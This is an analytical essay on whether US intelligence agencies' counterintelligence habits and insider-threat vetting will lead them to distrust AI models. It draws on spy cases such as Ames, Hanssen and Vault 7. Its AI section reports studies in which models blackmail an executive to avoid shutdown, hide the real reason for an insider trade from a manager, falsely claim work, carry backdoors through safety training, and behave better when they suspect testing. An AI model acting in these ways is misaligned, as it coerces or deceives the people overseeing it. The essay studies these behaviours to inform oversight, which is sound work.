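# Counterintelligence culture as a restraint on trusting AI models

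## How security agencies decide whom to trust

Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping spying, sabotage and betrayal directed at one's own organisation. Security agencies (intelligence services, defence ministries, armed forces and the bodies that guard their secrets) practise it on their own staff as well as on foreign spies. Unlike most employers, they investigate people before giving them access to secrets, tell each person only what the job requires, and keep watching employees who have done nothing wrong. These agencies have begun to give work to AI systems whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, and some people hope these habits will make the agencies quicker than civilian users to suspect a system that might betray them. This section uses the United States as its main example because most of the public evidence is American, with some from Britain and its allies.

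Executive Order 12333, the basic charter of US intelligence, defines counterintelligence more narrowly than everyday usage does, tying it to espionage, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers or terrorists. A clerk who leaks files out of anger, with no foreign handler, does not fit that definition well. In 2010 WikiLeaks published a mass of US military and diplomatic files that an army analyst had copied, and President Obama responded with *Executive Order 13587* (2011). The order required every agency that uses classified networks to run a programme to detect threats from its own people. It also set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write binding standards. According to a government memorandum, *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures*, officials began in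 2012 by addressing removable media, anonymous use of networks and weak access controls.

The policy and minimum standards that followed in November 2012 appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, a collection of the programme's founding texts. Under that policy an insider is "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and the insider threat is the danger that such a person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm US security. Motive plays no part in this. An employee who sends a secret file to the wrong address counts along with the spy who sells it, and a Pentagon training aid, DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, warns that the first can do as much damage as the second. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the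 Department of War in 2025.)

### From applicant to cleared analyst

Before a new intelligence analyst can do secret work, the US government has to vet her, which means checking whether she can be trusted with secrets. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists four stages: initiation, investigation, adjudication, and continuous vetting for as long as she stays eligible. She first fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and police record. Investigators then compare her answers with official records and interview people who know her. Britain's nearest equivalent, Developed Vetting, also combines a questionnaire, record checks and interviews.

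The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon body, conducts most American background investigations. It carries out around 2 million a year, as GAO's Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting*. In October 2022 about 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or to hold a sensitive post, and some 5 million of them worked for the Pentagon or its contractors.

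An adjudicator then decides the case. Since 2017 every agency has applied the thirteen criteria in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). They include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, money troubles, alcohol, criminal conduct, past handling of protected information and misuse of computers. Adjudicators weigh the whole person, including favourable facts. For each troubling episode they consider how serious and how recent it was, how old the applicant was at the time, and how likely she is to do it again. The guidelines state, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Adjudicators can therefore look for signs of disloyalty but cannot prove loyalty. They resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

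That last rule is not absolute. An adjudicator who finds a serious problem may still recommend a clearance with an exception if the agency can manage the specific risk, and a lesser problem may lead only to a warning. The process also relies heavily on what applicants disclose, which is partly why ODNI treats a deliberate lie on the questionnaire as a serious matter in itself.

Some agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, also use a polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Scientists have long disputed its accuracy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids agencies to act against anyone based solely on its readings. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed his polygraphs while spying for Moscow.

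In early 2025 agencies took 206 days on average to complete the fastest 90 per cent of first-time Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114, according to Czyz. The trend is hard to read, because GAO also found that 86 per cent of the timeliness statistics it checked for one quarter of 2024 were wrong, and that much of the reporting since 2020 had understated the delays. Officials say they corrected the method from fiscal year 2025, so some of the apparent slowing may reflect more accurate counting. The government's quarterly progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, puts DCSA's backlog at about 117,000 cases at the end of 2025, down 56 per cent since January of that year, and reports that 50 days have been cut from Top Secret investigations. DCSA is now looking to AI to speed up the process further. One of its officials told DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks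 from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, that the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring them up to a human.

Clearance delays are mixed evidence about the culture. An agency short of analysts will leave a post empty for half a year rather than fill it with somebody it has not checked, which few civilian employers would do. But GAO has kept the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2018, partly because of the delays, and nobody in authority defends them as a virtue.

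### Compartments and need-to-know

A clearance makes an analyst eligible to see classified information, but does not by itself give her access to any. Executive Order 13526, which governs such information, also requires her to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to have a need-to-know, meaning a reason for access that arises from her job. The colleague who holds a document must judge whether she has such a reason, and high rank is not enough.

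The most sensitive material is kept in compartments, each open only to people its managers have admitted by name. If our analyst studies Iranian missiles, she may be admitted to the compartment that protects one source but not to the next, though her clearance covers both. Security staff brief her on the rules when she is admitted and remove her from the list when her work changes. This limits how much any one traitor can give away, but it also separates facts that someone might usefully have combined. Obama's 2011 order reflects this tension in its opening lines, where one sentence calls for both immediate sharing with authorised users and vigilance.

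### Watching people who already have access

An analyst knows she is being monitored once she logs on. She has signed an agreement accepting that monitors may record her activity on any agency network and that prosecutors may use it against her, and a banner on the screen repeats the warning. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists the minimum that agencies must be able to capture on any device that holds or accesses national security information: keystrokes, screen images, copies of files, and the full content of email and chat. Software raises an alert when her behaviour matches a preset trigger. Some agencies can watch a user's screen almost live.

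Insider-threat staff read these signals alongside her personnel file, which may include disciplinary notes, performance reviews, travel claims and court-ordered deductions from her pay. They may also check her border crossings and credit reports. Within 30 days of starting, and every year after that, she takes training on how foreign services recruit insiders and how to report a colleague who shows warning signs. Obama's order bars the programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

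The task force reports that agencies have had difficulty installing monitoring on some parts of their networks, especially those that serve special access programmes, a type of compartment. Monitoring can therefore be thinnest around some of the most closely held secrets, where agencies rely on local audit tools instead.

Vetting continues after a person is cleared. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years, and someone could go bankrupt or become indebted to a foreign intelligence service between checks without anyone noticing. In 2018 the government began a reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, that replaces those reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Computers check criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records throughout the period of eligibility. William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, told Stars and Stripes (2021) that a drink-driving charge, for example,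 would reach his agency the next day. By January 2025 the government had enrolled the entire national security workforce, according to its own *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025). In May 2026 DCSA dropped periodic reinvestigations for defence contractors, according to Smith's *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026), though they must still submit a new questionnaire every five years.

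The reform still runs partly on old computer systems because their replacement has repeatedly missed deadlines. The government has moved the completion date from 2026 to 2028. Alerts that need human review have grown from roughly 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, though some of that growth must come from enrolling more people.

DCSA (2022) sets out a fixed order for handling an alert. Staff assess whether it is valid, investigators gather facts, and adjudicators suspend, revoke or uphold the person's eligibility. Suppose our analyst has run up gambling debts. The adjudicator will consider whether she reported them herself, told the truth when asked and sought help, and may suspend her access until the case is settled. If she loses her clearance, she can ask for a review inside the executive branch, but the ODNI guidelines give her no right to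 take the decision to court. She can also lose access just by changing jobs, since her need-to-know ends with the work that created it.

Several offices share the work of deciding whom to trust. Security offices run clearances and guard buildings and documents. Counterintelligence staff look for foreign services and the people they have recruited. The insider-threat programme combines information from both with records from personnel, computer security, the inspector general and law enforcement, consults lawyers and privacy officials, and passes serious cases to investigators such as the FBI. Another group deals mainly with computer systems, including AI. Before a system runs on a government network, an accountable official has to grant it an authority to operate, a formal approval based on an assessment of the system's security controls and the official's willingness to accept the remaining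 risk.

### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and access that let it carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The model is usually a large language model, which developers train on enormous quantities of text until it can plausibly continue any text it receives. Surrounding software gives the model a goal, lets it run a search, open a file or send a message, feeds the result back to it, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Developers don't write the model's behavior line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and the model works by doing arithmetic on them, so even an engineer with a complete copy of the model cannot read off why it did one thing and not another. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, cautions that this visible reasoning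 is not the internal process. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has built a tool that translates some of the internal activity into ordinary language. When one Claude model cheated on a training task, the translation suggested that it was also considering how to avoid detection. Graves calls the translation partial. The tool is also recent, and for years before it, the available methods amounted to studying outputs and logs.

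A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A model that suppresses a report to serve some aim of its own is misaligned, whereas one that misreads a date in the report has only made a mistake. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a fictional company's email. Claude found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Most of the 16 models that the company tested in similar set-ups showed some tendency to blackmail. The researchers had built the scenario to invite such behaviour, and Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) accept that behaviour in artificial tests may not recur in real use, but argue that a model with authorised access should still count as an insider.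 Their argument relies heavily on the official phrase "wittingly or unwittingly", which means they need not show that a model intends anything. They use "insider" to mean anyone or anything whose authorised access could harm the organisation.

Such models now run on classified networks, including the environments that the Pentagon labels Impact Levels 6 and 7.

### Distrust and restraint

Distrust is the belief that a system may betray its user, and restraint is acting on that belief by delaying, limiting or refusing the system's access. American rules for vetting people tie the two together. Adjudicators must resolve doubt in favour of national security, so a doubt about an analyst is already a reason to deny her access. The official who signs a system's authority to operate has more discretion. That official weighs the remaining risk against the agency's need for the system and may approve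 it despite remaining doubts.

An officer who thinks a model is unreliable, or worse, may therefore still field it because a superior has ordered it or because a rival state seems about to field its own. Access can also be limited for reasons other than distrust. Need-to-know rules keep documents from colleagues whom nobody suspects, and an agency may have no AI on its secret network only because the network is too old to run it. An outsider could easily mistake that absence for caution.

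Distrusting a model and not using it call for different evidence. A survey in which analysts say they doubt a chatbot's answers is evidence of distrust, but it doesn't show whether they stop using it. If an agency cancels a contract for a model, one has to find out why before crediting its counterintelligence culture, since a dispute over price or terms of use could also have ended the contract.

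## The argument that security agencies will distrust AI sooner than others

Nobody seems to have published in full the argument that counterintelligence habits will restrain the use of AI. People assert pieces of it, often in passing. Put together, the pieces make an argument with five premises:

1. Security agencies are suspicious even of people they have cleared.
2. They extend that suspicion from people to AI models.
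3. It leads them to put real limits on what AI may see and do.
4. They become suspicious sooner, or more strongly, than civilian users do.
5. Their suspicion survives orders to adopt AI and pressure from rivals.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

### If a premise fails

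Vetting rules describe what an agency has promised to do, so they don't establish that it remains suspicious of staff it has cleared. An agency might question applicants for months and then relax around colleagues it has employed for twenty years. If that is the usual pattern, the optimist is counting on a habit of suspicion that agencies lack, and they would be as comfortable with a model that had passed its entry tests as with an old colleague.

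The habit of suspicion, even if real, may apply only to people. Agencies would then treat a model as equipment, checking that it works and protecting it from hackers without asking whether it might act against them. There is some evidence of this. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that few specialists in personnel security are thinking about AI insiders. This is the impression of two people who know the field, not a survey result, and it dates from October 2025. But it counts against the idea that suspicion of people automatically extends to AI, because that suspicion should appear first among these specialists. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, treats AI as a tool for suspecting people, advising officers to use it to check whether their human sources are genuine and to watch for fabricators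 who use it.

Analysts' suspicion of AI makes an agency safer only if it leads to limits on AI. ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026) reports a CIA official's account of a new AI governance board and a plan for managing AI risk. The board could well impose limits, but the reason given for it is that people will not adopt AI they don't understand or trust. On that reasoning, distrust is an obstacle for the board to remove.

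Limits on AI do not always come from suspicion. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists a risk-averse culture among the things slowing AI across the government, along with staff shortages and procurement and funding problems. Most federal departments do little counterintelligence work, so if the CIA also moves slowly, its counterintelligence culture may have little to do with it.

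Even if the rest of the argument holds, security agencies may be no more careful with AI than civilian organizations such as banks. CIO Dive quotes Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, on her concerns about drift (a model's performance changing over time as the data changes), explainability and trustworthiness, and adds that private-sector executives have similar worries. Military training may still make some difference, since *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers some evidence that US Military Academy cadets judge the benefits and risks of AI better than similar members of the public. But good judgment includes trusting a machine when it is right, and cadets are not counterintelligence officers.

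Finally, security agencies may really be more suspicious of AI than others, and senior officials may still overrule them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes that line and calls the urgency of recent policy appropriate, but argues that alignment will matter more as models improve. It also describes how pressure to loosen limits can arise without orders from senior officials. A model that analyses intelligence well becomes more useful with access to more data, and one that plans operations well becomes more useful when connected to command systems, so keeping each limit means giving up more usefulness as the model improves. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025)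 is more critical, arguing that the wish to show superiority over China has led AI's promoters to accept general benchmark scores in place of proper tests of what a system does in use.

Statements about AI from current and former CIA officials have shifted since 2024. That year, Newsday reported that Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the agency, did not think a president would ever accept "the black box just told me so" as an answer. In April 2026, according to Graves, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "co-workers" would help to draft key judgments within the next couple of years. The two positions are compatible, because an analyst can still sign off on a judgment that AI helped to draft. Still, an agency deeply suspicious of models would presumably be late to let them do this work.

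### What people recommend and what they predict

Three claims are easily confused: that agencies should treat AI models as insiders, that they will, and that they will do so before companies do. A recommendation that agencies do this is not evidence that they will. It can even be evidence that they will not, since people seldom urge an agency to do what it is already doing.

Most of the published work recommends that security agencies treat AI models as insider risks. Graves, Pistillo and colleagues, and Martin and Mercer all do so because they think that agencies or their security staff have not yet adapted. Martin and Mercer made an earlier version of their case in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Pistillo and colleagues call AI models a coverage gap in existing insider programmes, partly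 because most official definitions of an insider refer to a person or personnel.

The closest thing to the comparative claim comes from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that regards the caution as a fault. It complains that organisations are delaying or abandoning AI agents over security fears and that the problem is "most dire" in US government agencies, which it calls risk-averse. Apart from the disapproval, this is close to what the optimist wants to hear. But the complaint covers the whole government, and much of the fear is about attackers exploiting security vulnerabilities rather than about the AI itself.

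Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*, an older critique of the intelligence agencies in particular, gives a different explanation for their slow adoption of AI. Officials there fear losing money, reputation or their position if a project fails, and they buy technology through slow processes that partly follow the Pentagon's. An official can be cautious for the sake of his career without distrusting AI, and he will move faster once his superiors start rewarding speed.

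Some writers do make predictions, but about other matters. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects what he calls the security apparatus to ask AI companies harder questions, beginning with what happens when they release a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. Those questions concern what other people might do with a model, so an official could press companies hard on them and still trust the copy on his own network.

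Optimists hope that security agencies will distrust AI sooner than others. Landau-Taylor (2025) predicts nearly the opposite in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that once the US government is convinced AI is powerful, it will drive development for military purposes, as it has with earlier technologies. An informal reply to that essay probably comes closest to stating the optimists' hope outright. It argues that people in government and the military are more used to thinking about adversaries and lack Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. The reply does not claim that this is obvious, and the dispute was about whether the state would spend heavily on more powerful AI, not whether officers would distrust the models they already had.

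*Whether governments will control AGI is important*, an online essay about state control of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can), grants that governments usually have more patience than corporations, but allows that a worse race between states might cancel the benefit. It also cites Dave Kasten's remark that American national-security officials come in at least two kinds: the cautious people who managed nuclear deterrence for decades, and the sort who ran Iran-Contra, the secret arms sales of the 1980s that paid for a rebel war in Nicaragua. Since both kinds held clearances, an argument from "security culture" depends on which kind will be in charge of AI.

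### Four reasons to distrust an AI system

A security officer who says he doesn't trust an AI system may mean that secrets could leak through it, that an enemy has tampered with it, that its vendor may interfere, or that the model itself may act against its users. Only the last fear is directly about misaligned models. A measure that deals with one of these fears can leave the others untouched or make them worse.

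An analyst might paste a paragraph from a secret report into a public chatbot and ask for a shorter version. The chatbot does exactly what she wants, but the secret is now on a company's servers. Security staff call an accidental release of this kind a spill. The agency can block the website or run a similar model on its own closed network. The second remedy works well against spills because the text stays inside the network, but if the model were misaligned, the agency would have given it access to secret files there.

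Counterintelligence staff most naturally fear tampering, because it involves a foreign enemy. Anthropic's researchers have shown how it could work by building models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on a particular trigger. The models otherwise behaved normally, passed standard safety evaluations and kept the hidden behaviour through further safety training. An agency can check where a model came from and who handled it during training, and refuse models from hostile countries. These measures help less with misalignment, which, as CNAS points out, can emerge from training with no adversary involved. The two problems overlap, since many of the same tools help to detect both and a tampered model may behave much like a misaligned one. An agency searching for backdoors might therefore also find misalignment.

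Fear of the vendor is harder to separate from fear of the model. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, partly, according to CNAS, over how to handle reliability and alignment in military work. CNBC reported in March that the Pentagon's chief technology officer thought Anthropic's Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain. Yet in April the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite a blacklist, according to an Axios report that Pistillo and colleagues cite. The agency reportedly used such models mainly to look for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems. Officials who believed that Mythos might turn on them would probably not have started with that task, so the blacklist looks more like the result of a dispute with a supplier than of fear of the model.

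The word "alignment" complicates this argument because officials' complaints about it can leave unclear whose wishes the model failed to follow. The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". An official using that definition could call a model misaligned for keeping to its developer's rules when the Pentagon wants it to follow different ones, even though the model may be doing exactly what its developer intended.

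Martin and Mercer illustrate the risk of a model itself acting against its users with an experiment in which a language model traded shares on an insider tip, although it had information that the company disapproved of insider trading. It consistently hid the real reason for the trade when it reported to its manager. This happened without a leak, tampering by an enemy or intervention by the vendor. The scenario was artificial, and Martin and Mercer caution that such conduct need not involve a human-like intention to deceive. CNAS cites a case closer to ordinary use, in which OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations typical of real traffic. OpenAI found that the model sometimes invented facts or claimed to have done things it had not, while its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. CNAS also notes that misbehaviour has so far been worse in experiments than in deployed systems.

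Much of the doubt that agencies express about AI is about whether it works, and belongs to none of these four. Graves excludes wrong answers and failed benchmarks from counterintelligence for this reason, and Raman's worry about drift is of the same kind. The armed forces learned this kind of doubt from accidents. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, and in 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet. CNAS writes that such accidents drove decades of investment in testing.

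Testing catches a weak system more reliably than a misaligned one. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, with people judging its success through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping. Engineering that would improve a clumsy arm may only make this one better at looking successful. An agency with a long record of doubting machines can therefore still be unprepared for a misaligned one.

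An agency may restrict an AI model because it worries about an insecure network, a compromised supply chain, an uncooperative vendor or misalignment. Imagining the other problems solved helps identify which one is behind a restriction. If the agency would lift the restriction once the first three were solved, it was not a precaution against misalignment.

### What agencies have that companies would have to build

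The best case for the argument is that agencies already use monitoring, investigators and adjudicators on their own staff. An ordinary company worried about its AI agents would have to create most of this, and persuade its managers to pay for it before anything had gone wrong. Congress also required the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, to develop standard ways of assessing AI models, and the intelligence agencies to set up testing before they buy models, including commercial ones that will run in classified settings.

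Agencies also train people to expect a subject who behaves well because someone is watching. That expectation fits current models well. In some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be under test more than 80 per cent of the time, against less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more. An engineer used to conventional software may be reassured when a model passes a test, but a counterintelligence officer who remembers that Ames passed his polygraphs has reason to ask how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

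The agencies' main advantage over other organizations is in what they know and what they can repair. They hold secret reporting on what hostile services are attempting. And if a model has been distorting analysis, Graves argues, only the government can reopen the judgments that relied on it, while the company that made the model can only patch it. The agencies' legal powers add less. An agency can refuse an applicant a clearance on mere doubt, which matters a great deal with people, but a model has no right of appeal anywhere, so a shipping firm can switch one off as freely as the CIA can.

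However, most of the people who understand how models work are outside the security agencies. CNAS says the relevant technical talent is concentrated in the private sector and recommends clearing outside experts in advance so that the government can call on them in a crisis. Personnel security may also be a weaker foundation than it looks. Martin and Mercer describe their own discipline as "immature and somewhat neglected" compared with cyber security, with many practices that rest on limited evidence. Much of the best-known evidence that models may act against their users, including the blackmail tests Graves relies on, came from an AI company testing its own and its competitors' products.

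The argument compares security agencies with civilian users, such as a hospital or insurance firm that buys a model and has neither counterintelligence officers nor anyone who can examine the model's internal workings. It would fail if it compared agencies with AI developers, because distrusting models is already the job of some of their researchers. But developers also have a conflict of interest, which Martin and Mercer liken to that of tobacco companies paying for research on smoking. An agency that applied its counterintelligence habits to AI would have every reason to check a vendor's assurances for itself, and it could assign the work to people whose careers don't depend on selling the model.

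## How security agencies have treated their own vetted staff

The argument starts from the claim that security agencies stay suspicious of people they have already cleared, and past spy cases offer a fair test of it. When a cleared officer turns out to have been a spy, Congress or an inspector general usually investigates and makes public what colleagues noticed, whom they told and what happened next. These cases are skewed towards failure, because nobody holds an inquiry into an officer who considered selling secrets and decided it was too risky. Still, a habit of suspicion should show in how people behaved as the warning signs accumulated, and the best-documented cases contain little evidence of it.

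### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

In 1983 the CIA put Ames in charge of a branch that checked whether its Soviet sources were genuine and safe. The job gave him access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. In April 1985, worried about debts from his divorce, he offered information to the KGB for $50,000. Two months later he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources. He had carried the documents out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer inspected packages. He kept spying until 1994. The Soviets executed ten of the people he betrayed.

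The Senate Intelligence Committee's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) is the fullest public account of what Ames's colleagues knew about him. They knew that he drank and that he was rich, but he never received an official reprimand in 31 years. In Rome he passed out in the street after an embassy reception and woke up in hospital, and his supervisor later extended his posting for a third year. Between 1985 and 1993 he took home about $336,000 in pay and spent nearly $1.4 million, including $540,000 in cash for a house. The security officer in Rome raised his drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer there, but Ames had said that his Colombian wife came from a wealthy family, and that seems to have satisfied people.

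In November 1989 a colleague who knew that the family of Aldrich Ames's wife was not wealthy reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. The investigator found three large cash transactions, then left on a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When the CIA reinvestigated Ames in 1991, one co-worker said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, though he withdrew the remark when pressed. The security officer who read the results saw no counterintelligence implications in them, and the polygraph examiners never saw them. Ames appeared deceptive when the examiners asked about foreign contacts, but he returned four days later and passed with a different examiner. The team looking for the source of the leaks took this as clearing him.

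Some CIA managers distrusted Ames, but this did little to restrict his access. The head of the Soviet division wanted him out, and in 1990 Ames moved to the Counterintelligence Center, where a manager had heard vague doubts about his trustworthiness but thought the posting "manageable". The new job gave him the identities of virtually every double agent the United States was running.

A joint CIA and FBI team finally caught Ames by examining employees instead of pursuing theories. In 1991 it listed 198 employees with access to the lost cases and picked 29 for closer attention. Of those 29, it examined only Ames's finances, and in 1992 it matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The committee credited the small group who did this work, at least one of whom had pressed for answers since 1985.

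### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Hanssen spent most of his 25 years at the FBI in Soviet counterintelligence, and he spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. At headquarters he had access to information about the bureau's most sensitive Soviet sources, at least three of whom were executed after he and others exposed them. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), found that in those 25 years the FBI never gave him a polygraph or asked him for a financial disclosure form. It reinvestigated him once, twenty years after hiring him.

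Robert Hanssen's security violations at the FBI were flagrant. He broke into colleagues' hard drives and then reported it himself, pretending he had done it to expose a flaw in the computer system, and nobody questioned him. When technicians later found that he had tried to install password-cracking software, he told the security manager that he had wanted to connect a colour printer. He repeatedly searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to check whether he was under investigation. The system could log such searches, but the FBI didn't review the logs unless someone had already made an allegation.

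In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. The two men later remembered the conversation differently, but the inspectors believed the supervisor had heard enough to follow up. He dismissed the information, partly because no rule required him to pass it on.

The FBI identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after it obtained evidence from a Russian source, and arrested him the following February. According to the inspectors, the bureau had based its internal security on trust, while other intelligence agencies were already using regular polygraphs, financial disclosure and computer audits. Security agencies therefore differed in how much they suspected their own staff, and the FBI, which was responsible for catching spies in the United States, had been among the least suspicious.

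### Ana Montes and Edward Snowden

Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service. Pistillo and colleagues, who use her as a precedent for insider risk from AI, note that she had access to the identities of American covert agents. Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined the agency in 1985, and vetting did not detect this when she was hired. She mostly memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so searches of bags and computers could find little.

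According to the FBI's published history of the case, a colleague acting only on a gut feeling told a security officer in 1996 that Montes might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed his notes. Four years later he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and remembered her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. Of the four cases, this one best supports the premise, because a hunch was enough for a security officer to question her. But she kept her access after the interview.

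Snowden was a contractor at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States. He worked as a systems administrator in Hawaii, which let him move around the network and copy files while attracting less attention than an analyst would. The House intelligence committee estimated in 2016 that he took about 1.5 million documents. It also listed warning signs, including quarrels with managers, though the journalist Barton Gellman and others disputed several of its details. The evidence about his vetting is firmer. A government review, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013, found that the private company that reinvestigated him in 2011 had learned little from anyone except his mother and his girlfriend.

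Nobody caught Edward Snowden before he gave National Security Agency documents to journalists and identified himself from Hong Kong in June 2013. Many people consider him a whistleblower because he exposed a mass collection of phone records that a federal appeals court later held to be unlawful. That matters in judging him, but it doesn't show that the agency was vigilant, because the agency could not have known what he planned to do with the files.

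### How a clearance can switch suspicion off

Adjudicators are supposed to resolve any doubt about an applicant against the applicant. Ames was treated in roughly the opposite way. His supervisors and investigators had many doubts about him, and each time they left him in place until somebody could prove something. The Senate Intelligence Committee thought that once an officer had got through training, the polygraph and a foreign posting, he became a "member of the club", and nobody challenged his fitness for further posts. Earlier checks then served as evidence against later worries. Ames's polygraph result outweighed what his co-workers had said about his money, and the examiner did not know what they had said.

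Kim Philby was already a Soviet agent when he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940, after a senior officer vouched for him because he knew the family. As Graves recounts, Philby rose to lead MI6's counterintelligence work against the Soviet Union and then became its chief liaison with American intelligence in Washington, so he could see his own service's doubts as they formed. In 1951 two of his friends fled to Moscow and the Americans insisted that he go home. MI6 let him resign, but many of his colleagues still believed in him. The foreign secretary cleared him in Parliament in 1955, and MI6 began using him again, as a source in Beirut, until he defected from there in 1963.

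Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, generalised from cases like these in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). The guide is for people who guard nuclear material, but its cases come from elsewhere, including the murder of Indira Gandhi by her own bodyguards. Most of its ten lessons are assumptions to avoid, such as that background checks will solve the problem, that staff follow the security rules, and that people will read red flags correctly. Before the Fort Hood shooting of 2009, in which an army psychiatrist killed thirteen people, colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombing, and his superiors had still given him good evaluations.

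Bunn and Sagan's list of mistakes about insider threats begins with the belief that serious insider problems happen elsewhere, which they call NIMO, for "not in my organisation". Casinos and diamond mines assume that any employee might steal, so they watch everybody. Organisations that regard their staff as a carefully screened elite, including intelligence agencies, have reason to keep stressing everyone's loyalty for the sake of morale. On this account, vetting itself makes organisations complacent, and some ordinary businesses are more suspicious of their employees than the CIA is. The comparison is imperfect because a casino can count its chips at the end of a shift, whereas copying a secret leaves the original in place. But that difference should make an intelligence agency warier than a casino.

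A simpler explanation also fits some of these facts. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant and brings no reward. One of Ames's subordinates in Rome searched the office database, concluded that Ames was hiding some of his meetings with a Soviet official, and told no senior manager. An officer in Ames's division described his posting to Rome as a good way to move a weak performer out of headquarters. People in any bureaucracy avoid reporting colleagues and transfer weak performers, even without special faith in vetting.

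### The Vault 7 leak

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The documents came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that built the tools. A CIA task force investigated the leak and reported in October 2017. Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of the report in June 2020, and the *Washington Post* covered it.

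The task force found that the unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. Staff shared administrators' passwords and could access old data indefinitely. The unit had no effective controls on removable media such as USB drives, and it had not compartmentalized most of its sensitive tools. Its network also lacked the user monitoring that the CIA ran on its main systems. The CIA could not determine how much the thief took, but it was at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps far more. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, from WikiLeaks. The task force concluded that if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state, the agency might still not know.

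A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had worked in the unit, in 2022, and he was sentenced to 40 years in prison in 2024. There had been warning signs in his case too. He had feuded with colleagues and managers, and when they took away some of his administrator rights, he restored them himself.

Vault 7 is the closest precedent for an intelligence service putting speed ahead of caution. The CIA officers involved had been vetted and polygraphed, and they were working on some of the agency's most dangerous tools years after President Obama had ordered every agency with classified networks to guard against insiders. They were building new technology that the rest of the agency wanted, on their own network, and their managers cared more about what they produced than how they stored it. Officials now under orders to field AI quickly have much the same incentives. Vault 7 involved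 only one unit, and the CIA deserves some credit for commissioning so blunt a report about itself, but it found the weaknesses only after the loss.

### James Angleton's hunt for moles

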